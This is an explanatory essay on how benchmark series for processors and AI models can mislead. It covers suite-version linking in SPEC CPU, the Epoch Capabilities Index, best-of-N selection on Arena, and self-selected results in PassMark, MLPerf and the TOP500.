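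The linked series showed mainstream integer performance rising 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52% a year. Over the next eight years it rose 4.6-fold, or 21% a year. Floating-point growth also slowed to 21% a year, from 64% before 2004. Preshing drew the integer trend line by eye, so the 21% integer figure is approximate, but the slowdown is too large to depend on exactly where he drew the line.

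Preshing also checked whether removing the six programs mattered. Including them raised most results from the 2006 suite, by up to 25%, but hardly changed the conclusions. This is because the inflated results also went into the conversion constants, which raised the converted scores from the older suites by a similar proportion, so the error largely cancelled.

This protection fails if the inflation grows after the changeover. Suppose the machines that ran both suites had few cores and gained 10% from parallel compilation, while machines six years later had more cores and gained 25%. The series would overstate growth by about 2% a year, a drift that could easily go unnoticed in a line drawn by eye.

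### Machines that took both tests

The machines tested on both the old and new versions of a benchmark are rarely a random sample, because manufacturers test what they are selling during the changeover and have little reason to run the new suite on ten-year-old products.

Suppose a new suite favors modern designs, so that current machines score 25% of their old result on it but machines from ten years ago would score only 20% of theirs. If only current machines are run on both suites, the conversion constant is 0.25. A ten-year-old machine with an old score of 20 then converts to 5, when it would really score 4. Compared with a current machine that scores 12 on the new suite, the linked series shows a 2.4-fold gain instead of a threefold one, or annual growth of 9.1% instead of 11.6%.

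If only old machines had been run on both suites, the constant would be 0.20. The old machine's score would convert correctly, but a current machine tested only on the old suite would get a converted score 20% too low. The best remedy is to run the new suite on hardware from several periods, which is possible as long as the old machines still work.

### The move to SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC's latest version change shows these problems in a series still in use. By April 2026, SPEC counted more than 51,000 results for the 2017 suite on its website. Testers published only about 300 results for the 2026 suite in roughly its first three months, according to *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026).

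Manufacturers kept using the 2017 suite for as long as they could. In July 2026, for example, SPEC published a 2017-suite result from xFusion for a server whose hardware had been on sale since May 2025. From 10 August to 2 November, SPEC published 2017-suite results only if the tester also submitted results from the new suite for the same configuration. The rule was meant to fill the website with new results, but it also gives analysts pairs of scores they can use to link the two suites. SPEC retired the 2017 suite on 17 November, although licence holders may still publish results elsewhere if they disclose the retirement.

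These pairs have two weaknesses for linking old and new scores. They come from machines that manufacturers were still promoting in late 2026, so they provide little evidence about old hardware. SPEC also let testers use different compilers and settings for the two suites, so some of the ratios will reflect a better compiler as well as the change of suite.

SPEC changed much of the content. It kept a few program names, such as gcc and omnetpp, but gave those programs new workloads or newer source code. In the integer speed tests, it quadrupled the memory requirement to 64 gigabytes and made more of the programs split their work across cores. The word "speed" in the test's name has therefore shifted from meaning mostly how fast one core works towards meaning how fast a whole processor works.

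Li and colleagues ran the old and new suites on nine server processors released between 2017 and 2024. In the integer throughput tests, the processors failed to find the next instruction in the nearest cache about twice as often with the new suite. Wrong predictions about which path a program would take fell by more than half, from 3.12 to 1.43 per thousand instructions. A chip designed around accurate prediction would lose some of its advantage on the new suite, and a chip with a large instruction cache would gain.

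The new chess program, Stockfish, shows how new content can favour new hardware. Two of its three workloads evaluate positions with a small neural network. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* reports that on one recent Intel processor, letting the compiler use all the chip's instructions raised the Stockfish score from 6.4 to 12. Much of the gain came from an instruction that suits neural networks and is missing from older chips. Stockfish is one of 14 programs in its suite, so this gain raises the composite score by nearly 5%.

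ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* compared three current systems, from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, on the old and new suites. Their ranking barely changed. With one copy of each integer program, the new scores were 55% to 58% of the old ones. For floating-point programs, the Intel system scored 54% of its old result and the Nvidia system 46%.

A single conversion constant would work well for the integer tests on these machines. For the floating-point tests, a constant of 50% would make Nvidia's converted score about 9% too high and Intel's about 7% too low. ServeTheHome's runs were unofficial, and all three systems were current models, so the comparison can't show whether old chips suddenly look worse on this suite too. SPEC is more pessimistic about conversion and published two charts, without naming the machines, to show that the correlation between the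 suites is far from perfect.

### Revised AI tests

AI benchmarks become outdated faster than processor suites. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, whereas SPEC kept its previous suite for nine. Old AI models can also be harder to retest than old chips. If a company has withdrawn a model and never released its weights, outsiders can't run it on a new test.

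In the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis measured 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Most of that rise must be real, because a new selection of questions could hardly turn 8% into 68%. But the 60-point difference is not an exact measure of the improvement. If the refinement removed questions with faulty answers, for example, even an unchanged model would probably have gained a few points. Running one early model on HLE-Diamond would show how much the change of questions affected its score.

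Artificial Analysis has the same problem with its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and reached version 5 in October 2026. When the publisher of a composite score replaces one of the benchmarks, a model's score can change even though the model is the same. A forecaster who has saved scores from different versions shouldn't plot them on one line. It is safer to take every model's score from the latest version, if that version still includes the old models.

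### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index extends linking to dozens of tests at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the data, paid for the research and employs two of the paper's five authors.

The method gives each model a capability C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The equation is:

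expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve relating capability to score has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula used for Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model.

In the invented example below, both benchmarks have a slope of 3. Model P came out before the new test existed, and nobody ran model R on the old one.

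| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 35% | – |
| Q | 82% | 18% |
| R | – | 65% |

Model Q took both tests, so its scores can be used to link them. According to the equation, Q's score of 82% on the old test means that its capability is 0.5 above that test's difficulty, and its score of 18% on the new test means that its capability is 0.5 below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 1.0 harder. P's capability is 0.2 below the difficulty of the old test and R's is 0.2 above the difficulty of the new one, so R is 1.4 more capable than P, although they never took the same test.

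With real data the slopes are also unknown, and different models' scores imply different gaps in difficulty between the same two tests. A computer therefore searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To strengthen the links between benchmarks, they kept only models with results on at least four of them.

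The equation would fit equally well if someone added the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretched the whole scale and made the slopes flatter to match. The paper fixes the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium setting) at 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one with a score of 130.

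### What the index assumes

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't literally true. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The curve also runs from 0% to 100%, but random guessing earns about 25% on many multiple-choice tests, and faulty answer keys can make 100% impossible.

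The method also assumes, less visibly, that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same over time. Contamination can violate this assumption. Suppose that, in the example, the old test's answers leak before model Q is trained, and Q scores 92% on that test instead of 82%. Because the method doesn't account for the leak, it estimates that the new test is about 1.3 harder than the old one, not 1.0. The estimated gap between P and R grows from 1.4 to 1.7, even though neither was trained on the leaked answers. One leak has less influence in a network of 38 benchmarks, but leaks on many older tests would push the trend in the same direction.

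The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data look much the same whether a test is somewhat too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The links are therefore weakest at the recent end of the series, which matters most to a forecaster.

### Tests of the index

In the paper's main analysis, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For comparison, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting had 2.65.

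Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but weaker evidence against a fault that most of the benchmarks share.

One test for a shared fault, developers tuning models to benchmarks, compared recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, equal to two or three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, and a developer can tune a model to a test without publishing the score, so it could have missed a modest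 amount of tuning.

Another check compared Epoch's scale with estimates from the evaluation group METR. For each AI model, METR estimates how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Capability on Epoch's scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's estimates, while the median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The combined scale seems to capture something that a typical single benchmark misses, though comparing models from several years inflates this correlation too.

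The shape of the curve is harder to check. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost as good. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Because the distances between scores come from modelling assumptions, the index is stronger evidence that one model is ahead of another than that progress has sped up.

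Ho and colleagues' most striking finding is that growth in their index almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's measure shows a similar acceleration at about that time. A critic argues that both accelerations could reflect a common fault in measurement, because people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method for spotting accelerations found one in 38% of the cases where none had occurred. The agreement with METR's measure makes a real acceleration more likely, but the index alone is weak evidence for it.

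### The latest readings

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. A week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. In September it had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points equal about four months of progress.

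The figure was higher earlier in the year. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI's May 2026 update put the pace at about 15.5 points a year, up from roughly 8 before 2024. The difference between 15.5 and the later figure of 14 may come from new models, different starting dates or revised scores for old models. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as data arrive, so a 2024 model's score can change two years later.

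The method has also changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian model that builds uncertainty into the results and replaced the paper's simpler fitting procedure. Aigazine reports that the index now takes each model's best result across all settings instead of scoring each setting separately, which could raise the scores of models that testers have run in many configurations. The separate scores for fields such as software and mathematics still use the older procedure, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't show long-term trends.

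Two indexes with the same name may not share a scale. Anthropic runs an internal version of the index that adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. According to a reference page on Epoch AI, the internal and public scores aren't comparable because too few results connect the two sets of benchmarks. A forecaster should take every score in a series from one publisher and one release of the index, and record the release date.

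## Publishing only the best of many tries

A score from a fair run of an unchanged test can still mislead if the developer tried many versions of its product and published only the highest result. This practice is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions tested. The winning version is probably a little better than the others, but it was probably also lucky.

### How much the winner gains

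Suppose a company trains N variants of a model and tests them all on Arena. We can work out its expected advantage in four steps.

1. The variants' true ratings, which they would reach after an unlimited number of votes, differ from one another. Call the standard deviation of these ratings t. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the variants lie within t points of the average.
2. Each measured rating also contains luck, because only a limited number of users voted. Call the standard deviation of this noise s. Noise and true differences are independent, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).
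3. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies, on average, m(N) standard deviations above the middle. The winner's expected excess over the average variant is therefore m(N) × √(t² + s²).
4. True differences and luck contribute to that excess in proportion to their squares. A share of t² ÷ (t² + s²) is real, and the rest is luck.

No simple formula gives m(N) exactly, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of m(N) for up to 200 draws. The table uses these values for a case where t and s are both 10 points.

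| Variants tested | m(N) | Apparent gain | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 32 | 16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 35 | 18 |

With 27 variants, the combined standard deviation is 14.1 points and the expected gain is twice that, or 28. If the average variant's true rating is 1,400, the company will publish a rating of about 1,428 for a model whose true rating is about 1,414. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries, and ten variants give more than three quarters of the gain from 27.

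For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues approximate the noise as s = 347 ÷ √votes, which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 2 after 30,000. The true spread t is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what the developer changed between variants, and outsiders rarely see the losing variants' scores.

### The audit of Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which contains the ArenaHard training experiment, is mainly an audit of how Arena treats different developers. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its two-model contests) with data on 243 public models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, and the team began investigating after one of the company's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. Cohere competes on Arena, which is a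 reason for caution, especially where the paper moves from counting models to explaining why the counts differ.

Arena's public records don't include private tests. To find them, the team collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ratings. The answers pointed to 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

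This method can misidentify models. Several of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. Meta's count was also likely to be high in this period because the company was about to launch Llama 4. It soon took second place with an experimental version of Maverick. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the 27 variants were candidates for that entry or how widely their scores varied, so outsiders can't use the formula to calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

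Singh and colleagues described private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public for over a year. LMSYS (2024) had indeed announced that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had left this unclear.

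LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere first tested privately for their experiments, and that they found no private tests by academic laboratories. Both accounts could be accurate if the option was open to everyone but few developers knew about it.

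### Unequal sampling and retired models

The audit also found that some models appeared in battles far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the battles the team collected. The busiest models from the start-up Reka and the non-profit Allen AI reached only about 3%.

These maximum rates probably exaggerate the difference, because choosing the busiest day is itself best-of-N selection. A company with many models has more chances of an unusually high count, and OpenAI's figure comes from 34 battles out of 100 on a single day. Arena also openly shows new and leading models more often. Appearing more often makes a model's rating depend less on luck, but it also gives the developer more user questions to train on. Cohere's share of Arena's questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

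LMArena also disputed the audit's figure of 8.8% for open models' share, and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences the audit did not count as fully open. With these included, the audit's own figures for data access add up to 38.6%.

The retirement of old models matters more to anyone building a long series. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

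A retired model's rating reflects the questions people asked while it was active, and those questions have since changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have a lower rating than it would earn today. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When they retired one model before the mix of tasks shifted, the ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed.

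### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried best-of-N selection on Arena. They submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the team had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. The paper now includes them, and they extend about 21 points on either side of each score. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. So the result gives no reason to think that Arena's ratings are noisier than the intervals indicate. But it shows that a company could move up four places without improving its model, by publishing the 1,069 and withdrawing the 1,052. By the formula, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies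 adds 6 points on average at this level of noise.

The team also submitted two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both final candidates for release, which each did slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but if the two variants were equally good, a gap of 38 points would occur only about 3% of the time. True differences between finalists can therefore be large, though one pair is far too little data to estimate them.

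### Luck and real differences

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 to see how the gain grows with N. In the paper's main text and appendix, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10. The 100-point figure seems to be left over from the first version of the paper, since LMArena was replying to a claim of more than 100 points. The abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference gives neither figure. The 50-point figure is the better one to use because the appendix explains how they modelled it.

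LMArena called the simulation's variance arbitrary, and its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this choice determined the whole result. The formula supports the objection, since a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a combined standard deviation of 27 points, while a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires 65. The revised simulation generates individual battles and fits ratings to them as Arena does, but it still requires an assumption about how much the variants differ.

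LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, so any gain would come from luck. It reports a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With t = 0, the formula gives 14 points (2.25 × 6.3). Ties may explain most of the difference, because a tied vote adds less noise than a win or a loss. If 30% of votes were ties, the formula would give 12 points. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case, but they replace m(N) with √(2 ln N), an upper limit well above the true value when N is 50. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck can raise a score.

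Singh and colleagues and *Feedback on Figure 7* disagree mainly about whether gains from real differences between variants count as bias. In one example, Singh and colleagues assume 50 variants with a true spread (t) of 20 points and 3,000 votes each. They estimate the gain at about 56 points, but the exact m(N) gives 47. About 43 of those 47 points come from real differences between the variants, and 4 come from luck. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as inflation of the leaderboard. *Feedback on Figure 7* counts only the luck as bias, because Arena considers finding the best variant part of its job.

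New votes can reduce the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck, because votes cast after the company has chosen its winner played no role in the choice and aren't biased in its favour. Suppose 1,200 votes from private testing left a rating 14 points too high. Another 1,200 votes would cut the error to about 7 points, and 10,800 new votes would cut it to 1.4. LMArena is right that this bias fades towards zero. But the 43 points of real difference remain however many people vote, because Arena's users do prefer the winner to the average variant.

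Whether those points count as AI progress depends on why users prefer the winner. It might reason better, or it might only have a friendlier tone. The next table splits the true spread of 20 points between these two causes, using invented numbers (10² + 17.3² = 20²).

| Source of differences between variants | Standard deviation | Share of the winner's 47-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | 10 | 11 points |
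| Qualities that only Arena's voters reward | 17.3 | 32 points |
| Luck in 3,000 votes | 6.3 | 4 points |

In this case, 11 points of the gain from the company's choice are real progress, and collecting fresh votes corrects only 4 of the other 36. With a different mixture, nearly all of the gain could be general improvement.

The ArenaHard experiment and the experimental Maverick's chatty style are some evidence that qualities specific to Arena can matter a great deal. The Decoder also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, who grew suspicious after a Gemini model ranked far above second place but disappointed him when he used it, though this is one person's impression of one model. A developer could measure the mixture by running the winner and the rejected variants on unrelated tests, but outsiders can't because they don't have the rejected variants.

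### Rules since April 2026

Arena has since changed its rules to deal with part of the problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, allows every developer to test multiple variants privately, as far as capacity permits. If a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends.

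Another rule addresses what happened with Maverick. A company may have a model listed up to two weeks before its general release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

The rule on preliminary scores is broader than the one LMArena proposed in 2025, which would have applied only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. But the proposal required 2,000 fresh votes, while the current rules require only "enough" and don't specify whether Arena drops the earlier votes. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the boost from luck would remain when it removed the preliminary label.

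According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 Arena dropped earlier votes for Claude Fable 5 and recalculated its scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month. The log gives no reason. In May, Arena also began counting votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into battles. The extra votes reduced the noise, but the change also brought in longer and harder questions, so it may have shifted scores too.

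Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit how many a company could test at once, suggesting three. Arena adopted neither proposal. LMArena says it publishes scores only for models that the public can use, and that pre-release testing lets its community try the newest systems. Such testing was already common by April 2025, when LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) reported more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

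Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the scores of unfinished products private. Publishing only the number of variants behind each release would reveal much less than publishing their scores, and it would give readers the N they need for a rough correction, although they would still have to guess t.

### Record scores when N grows

Selection changes the trend when the number of variants each company tests (N) changes. If every company tests the same number each year, and t and s also stay the same, selection adds the same number of points to every winner, so it doesn't affect the trend.

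Suppose the leading developer tests one variant before its first release and 27 before a release two years later, and t and s are both 10 points. Selection then adds 28 points to the record over the two years, or 14 a year, and half of that gain is luck. Arena's top rating has risen by roughly 105 points a year, so selection would account for about an eighth of the rise, which is worth correcting for but could not explain the trend.

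Selection can also make progress appear to slow down. If the developer goes from 27 variants to 100 over the next two years, selection adds only another 7 points to the record, or less than 4 a year. Measured growth is then about 10 points a year lower than before, even if the underlying models improve just as fast. An analyst who didn't know how many variants the developer tried could mistake this drop for a slowdown in AI progress.

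Selection has a much larger effect on rankings than on a trend of several years. Only 34 points separate Arena's first and fifteenth models, so an uncorrected 14 points of luck could move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues note that a Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model regained the lead on the 21st. They consider it unlikely that a company could do this without testing several variants at once.

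The highest rating tends to be too high even when each firm tests only one model. If ten firms have equally good models and each rating has 10 points of noise, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. The record therefore tends to rise as more firms enter.

A forecaster can remove much of the luck by using ratings that Arena has recalculated after many new votes, instead of the scores companies announced at launch. This works less well for models that Arena retired early, because they stopped collecting votes. If early scores are still inflated by luck and recent ones are not, the series will understate progress.

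Publishing only the best of many tries also inflates scores on fixed exams. Suppose a company has 27 variants that each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and it tests them all on the same 100 questions. The standard deviation of their scores is 5 percentage points, so the best variant will score about 60% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would score about 53%. On Arena, new votes gradually correct the inflated score, but on a fixed exam someone has to test the winning variant on new questions.

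## Who submits results and who stays away

A benchmark series can mislead even if every company tests a single version of its product on an unchanged test. Most published results are self-selected, meaning that they exist only because someone chose to run the test and submit the outcome. If that choice depends on how good the product is, the published results are a skewed sample. The size of the error follows from a short formula, where m is the share of products with no published result:

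published average − true average = m × (average of products submitted − average of products missing)

If 30% of phones are missing from the results and they score 40 points lower than the others, the published average is 12 points too high. The yearly gain in points is still right unless the missing share or the score gap changes.

Which results are missing depends on who runs the test. Hardware makers submit their own results to SPEC and MLPerf and have little reason to publish poor ones, so the published results usually overstate the level of performance. If weak products drop out over time, the results also overstate the rate of improvement. PassMark relies heavily on people who test their own computers. Most owners never do this, and the average can rise or fall as the mix of people who do changes. Independent testers choose what to run and tend to pick new and popular products. If they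 later test only the old products that people remember, the past looks better than it was and growth looks too slow.

### PassMark's falling average

In February 2025, laptops tested with PassMark's software scored 3.4% lower on average than in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) reports that this was the first yearly drop since the company began keeping records in 2004. The FPS Review's *PassMark Reports Its First Yearly Drop in Average CPU Performance Since 2004* (2025) gives the underlying figures.

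| | 2024 average | 2024 samples | Early 2025 average | Early 2025 samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 26,436 | 186,053 | 26,311 | 47,810 | −0.5% |
| Laptops | 14,632 | 101,316 | 14,130 | 25,541 | −3.4% |

TechSpot (2025) said the simplest explanation for this was that newer processors were no longer getting faster. But the chart averages results from whatever processors people happened to test, old or new. PassMark explains in its notes to *CPU Market Share* (2025), another chart built from the same kind of submissions, that the results represent processors in use, not processors bought, and partly reflect machines sold over the previous 5 to 10 years.

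PassMark also charts the fastest processor tested each year. *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (Temsamani, 2025) reports that the fastest laptop processor's score on that chart had risen 6.8%, even as the average laptop score fell. The fastest desktop processor's score had not changed for three years.

Temsamani also points out that the 2025 figures covered only 41 days. They still included 25,541 laptop results, so sample size was not the problem. Even if individual laptops' scores had a standard deviation of 10,000 points, chance would typically move the average by only about 63 points, and it fell by 502. A more serious problem is that the people who submit results in a few winter weeks may differ from those who submit over a whole year. Laptop results arrived at about 620 a day in the 2025 period, compared with about 280 a day in 2024.

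PassMark had no definite explanation. TechSpot reports that the company suggested people might be choosing machines that are cheaper or use less power, or that unnecessary software or Windows 11 might be slowing computers down. A shift to cheaper or lower-power machines could lower the average even if every new chip were faster than the one it replaced, as in this invented example.

| | Basic laptops | Fast laptops | Average of all results |
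|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 score | 8,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| 2024 share of results | 50% | 50% | |
| 2025 score | 8,800 | 22,000 | 13,420 |
| 2025 share of results | 65% | 35% | |

Both kinds of laptop improve by 10%, but the average falls by 4% because more of the results come from basic machines. An analyst can remove this effect by applying the 2024 shares to the new scores. Half of 8,800 plus half of 22,000 is 15,400, 10% above the 2024 average. Doing the same for PassMark's real series would require the scores and shares of each processor model. PC Perspective's *PassMark Measures A Drop In Average PC Performance For The First Time* (2025) notes that the yearly figures don't include models, so the shift to cheaper machines remains a plausible guess.

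The mix may since have begun to shift the other way. Gartner (2026) expected memory to reach 23% of the cost of a PC's components, up from 16% in 2025, and PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. With fewer cheap laptops on sale, the average new laptop would score higher even if chips didn't improve. But IDC (2026) forecast that PC shipments would fall by 11.3% in 2026 and prices would rise by 18.3%. People who can't afford a new computer keep the old one, and some of them will test it, which would lower the average. The net effect on PassMark's average is hard to predict.

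### MLPerf and its entrants

MLPerf is a set of AI tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The training tests measure how long a computer system takes to train a model to a required accuracy. The inference tests measure how quickly a system produces answers from a trained model. In the closed division, all entrants use the same model, so differences in the results mostly reflect hardware and software. In the open division, entrants may change the model or the method, which allows new ideas but makes the results hard to compare.

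MLCommons (2025) counted 20 submitting organisations in the June 2025 training round, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists 20 for November. The June 2026 round had 24, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION*. Although the totals were steady, many of the participants changed. Thirty organisations appear on at least one of the three lists, and only 13 appear on all of them. Google took part in June 2025 and June 2026 but not in November 2025.

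Most entrants sell or rent servers built around another company's chips, so dozens of results can reflect the same few chips. An average over all the entries would also change whenever a newcomer entered a small system. It is safer to follow one type of chip from round to round, or to compare only firms that entered every round.

Digital Today reports that 23 companies submitted 451 results to the April 2026 inference round. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google entered its Trillium chip in April 2025 but submitted no chip of its own in September and left its newest, Ironwood, out of the 2026 round. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the tests, and told Kim that it intended to submit results later. Only Nvidia's platform had a result for every model.

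A missing chip may still be fast, because its maker may see little to gain from submitting results. If the best chip is missing, the record is too low, and it jumps once that chip is entered. If only weak chips are missing, the record is unaffected but the average is too high. The record is therefore more reliable than the average when the missing chips are likely to be weak, but less reliable when they are likely to include one from a company as strong as Google.

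The tests also change between rounds. In November 2025 the seven training tests included computer vision and graph neural networks, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) gives seven results for the June 2026 round. None of them is for computer vision or graph neural networks, and two are for new tests based on the language models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. The inference tests changed even more. NVIDIA (2026) gives results for 12 scenarios across five models, and only two of those scenarios had appeared in an earlier round.

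Entrants help write the tests. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026), MLCommons thanks employees of Nvidia and Krai for creating the video-generation test, and employees of Dell and AMD for another. These people know the technology better than most outsiders could, but their employers benefit if the tests suit their products. Working with rivals limits how far any one company can shape the tests in its favor.

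### What a faster training time consists of

Vendors like to announce how much faster they have trained a model than in the previous round. Such a speed-up combines several changes:

speed-up = increase in number of chips × hardware gain per chip × gain from software and scaling

Suppose a company trained a model in 32 minutes on 2,048 chips last year, and this year does it in 4 minutes on 8,192 newer chips. The headline speed-up is eightfold, but the company used four times as many chips, so the speed-up per chip is twofold. If the newer chip is 1.6 times as fast as the old one, software and scaling account for the remaining factor of 1.25 (4 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 8). Scaling here refers to the time chips lose waiting for one another. That loss usually grows with the size of the system, so the software itself may have improved by more than 25%.

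NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026) reports that its GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as its GB200 systems at the same scale in the June 2026 round. Both results come from one company in one round, so they isolate the effect of hardware better than a comparison between years would. But "up to" means that 1.6 is the best case, so the figure is a selected result. To isolate the effect of software, an analyst needs to compare results from the same number of the same chips in consecutive rounds.

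The full eightfold gain is the right figure for estimating how soon a company could finish a large training run. For estimating how fast chips improve, the right figure is 1.6, because the eightfold gain includes the effect of using more chips and would greatly overstate the improvement in the technology.

The number of chips matters as much as the training time. Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B to the required accuracy in 7.07 minutes, but it used 8,192 chips, or about 965 chip-hours. Its record on DeepSeek-V3 was 2.02 minutes. The server maker ASUS took 84.85 minutes on the same model, 42 times as long, and called its result "competitive" in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), where entrants describe their results in their own words. If ASUS used a small system, it may have done just as well per chip.

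Nvidia's technical post attributes its 8,192-chip DeepSeek-V3 result to GB300 systems, but its benchmark page attributes the 8,192-chip run to GB200 systems. Anyone working out how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software would need to look up the original entry.

### China's absence from the TOP500

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, which makes it one of the longest-running series in computing. It uses Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of linear equations with high-precision numbers. Owners have to run the test and send in the result, and many don't.

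China had 227 systems on the TOP500 list in late 2019 and the United States had 118, according to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*. By June 2026, China had 30 and the United States had 162, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). China's count fell because its institutions largely stopped submitting results, not because Chinese supercomputing collapsed.

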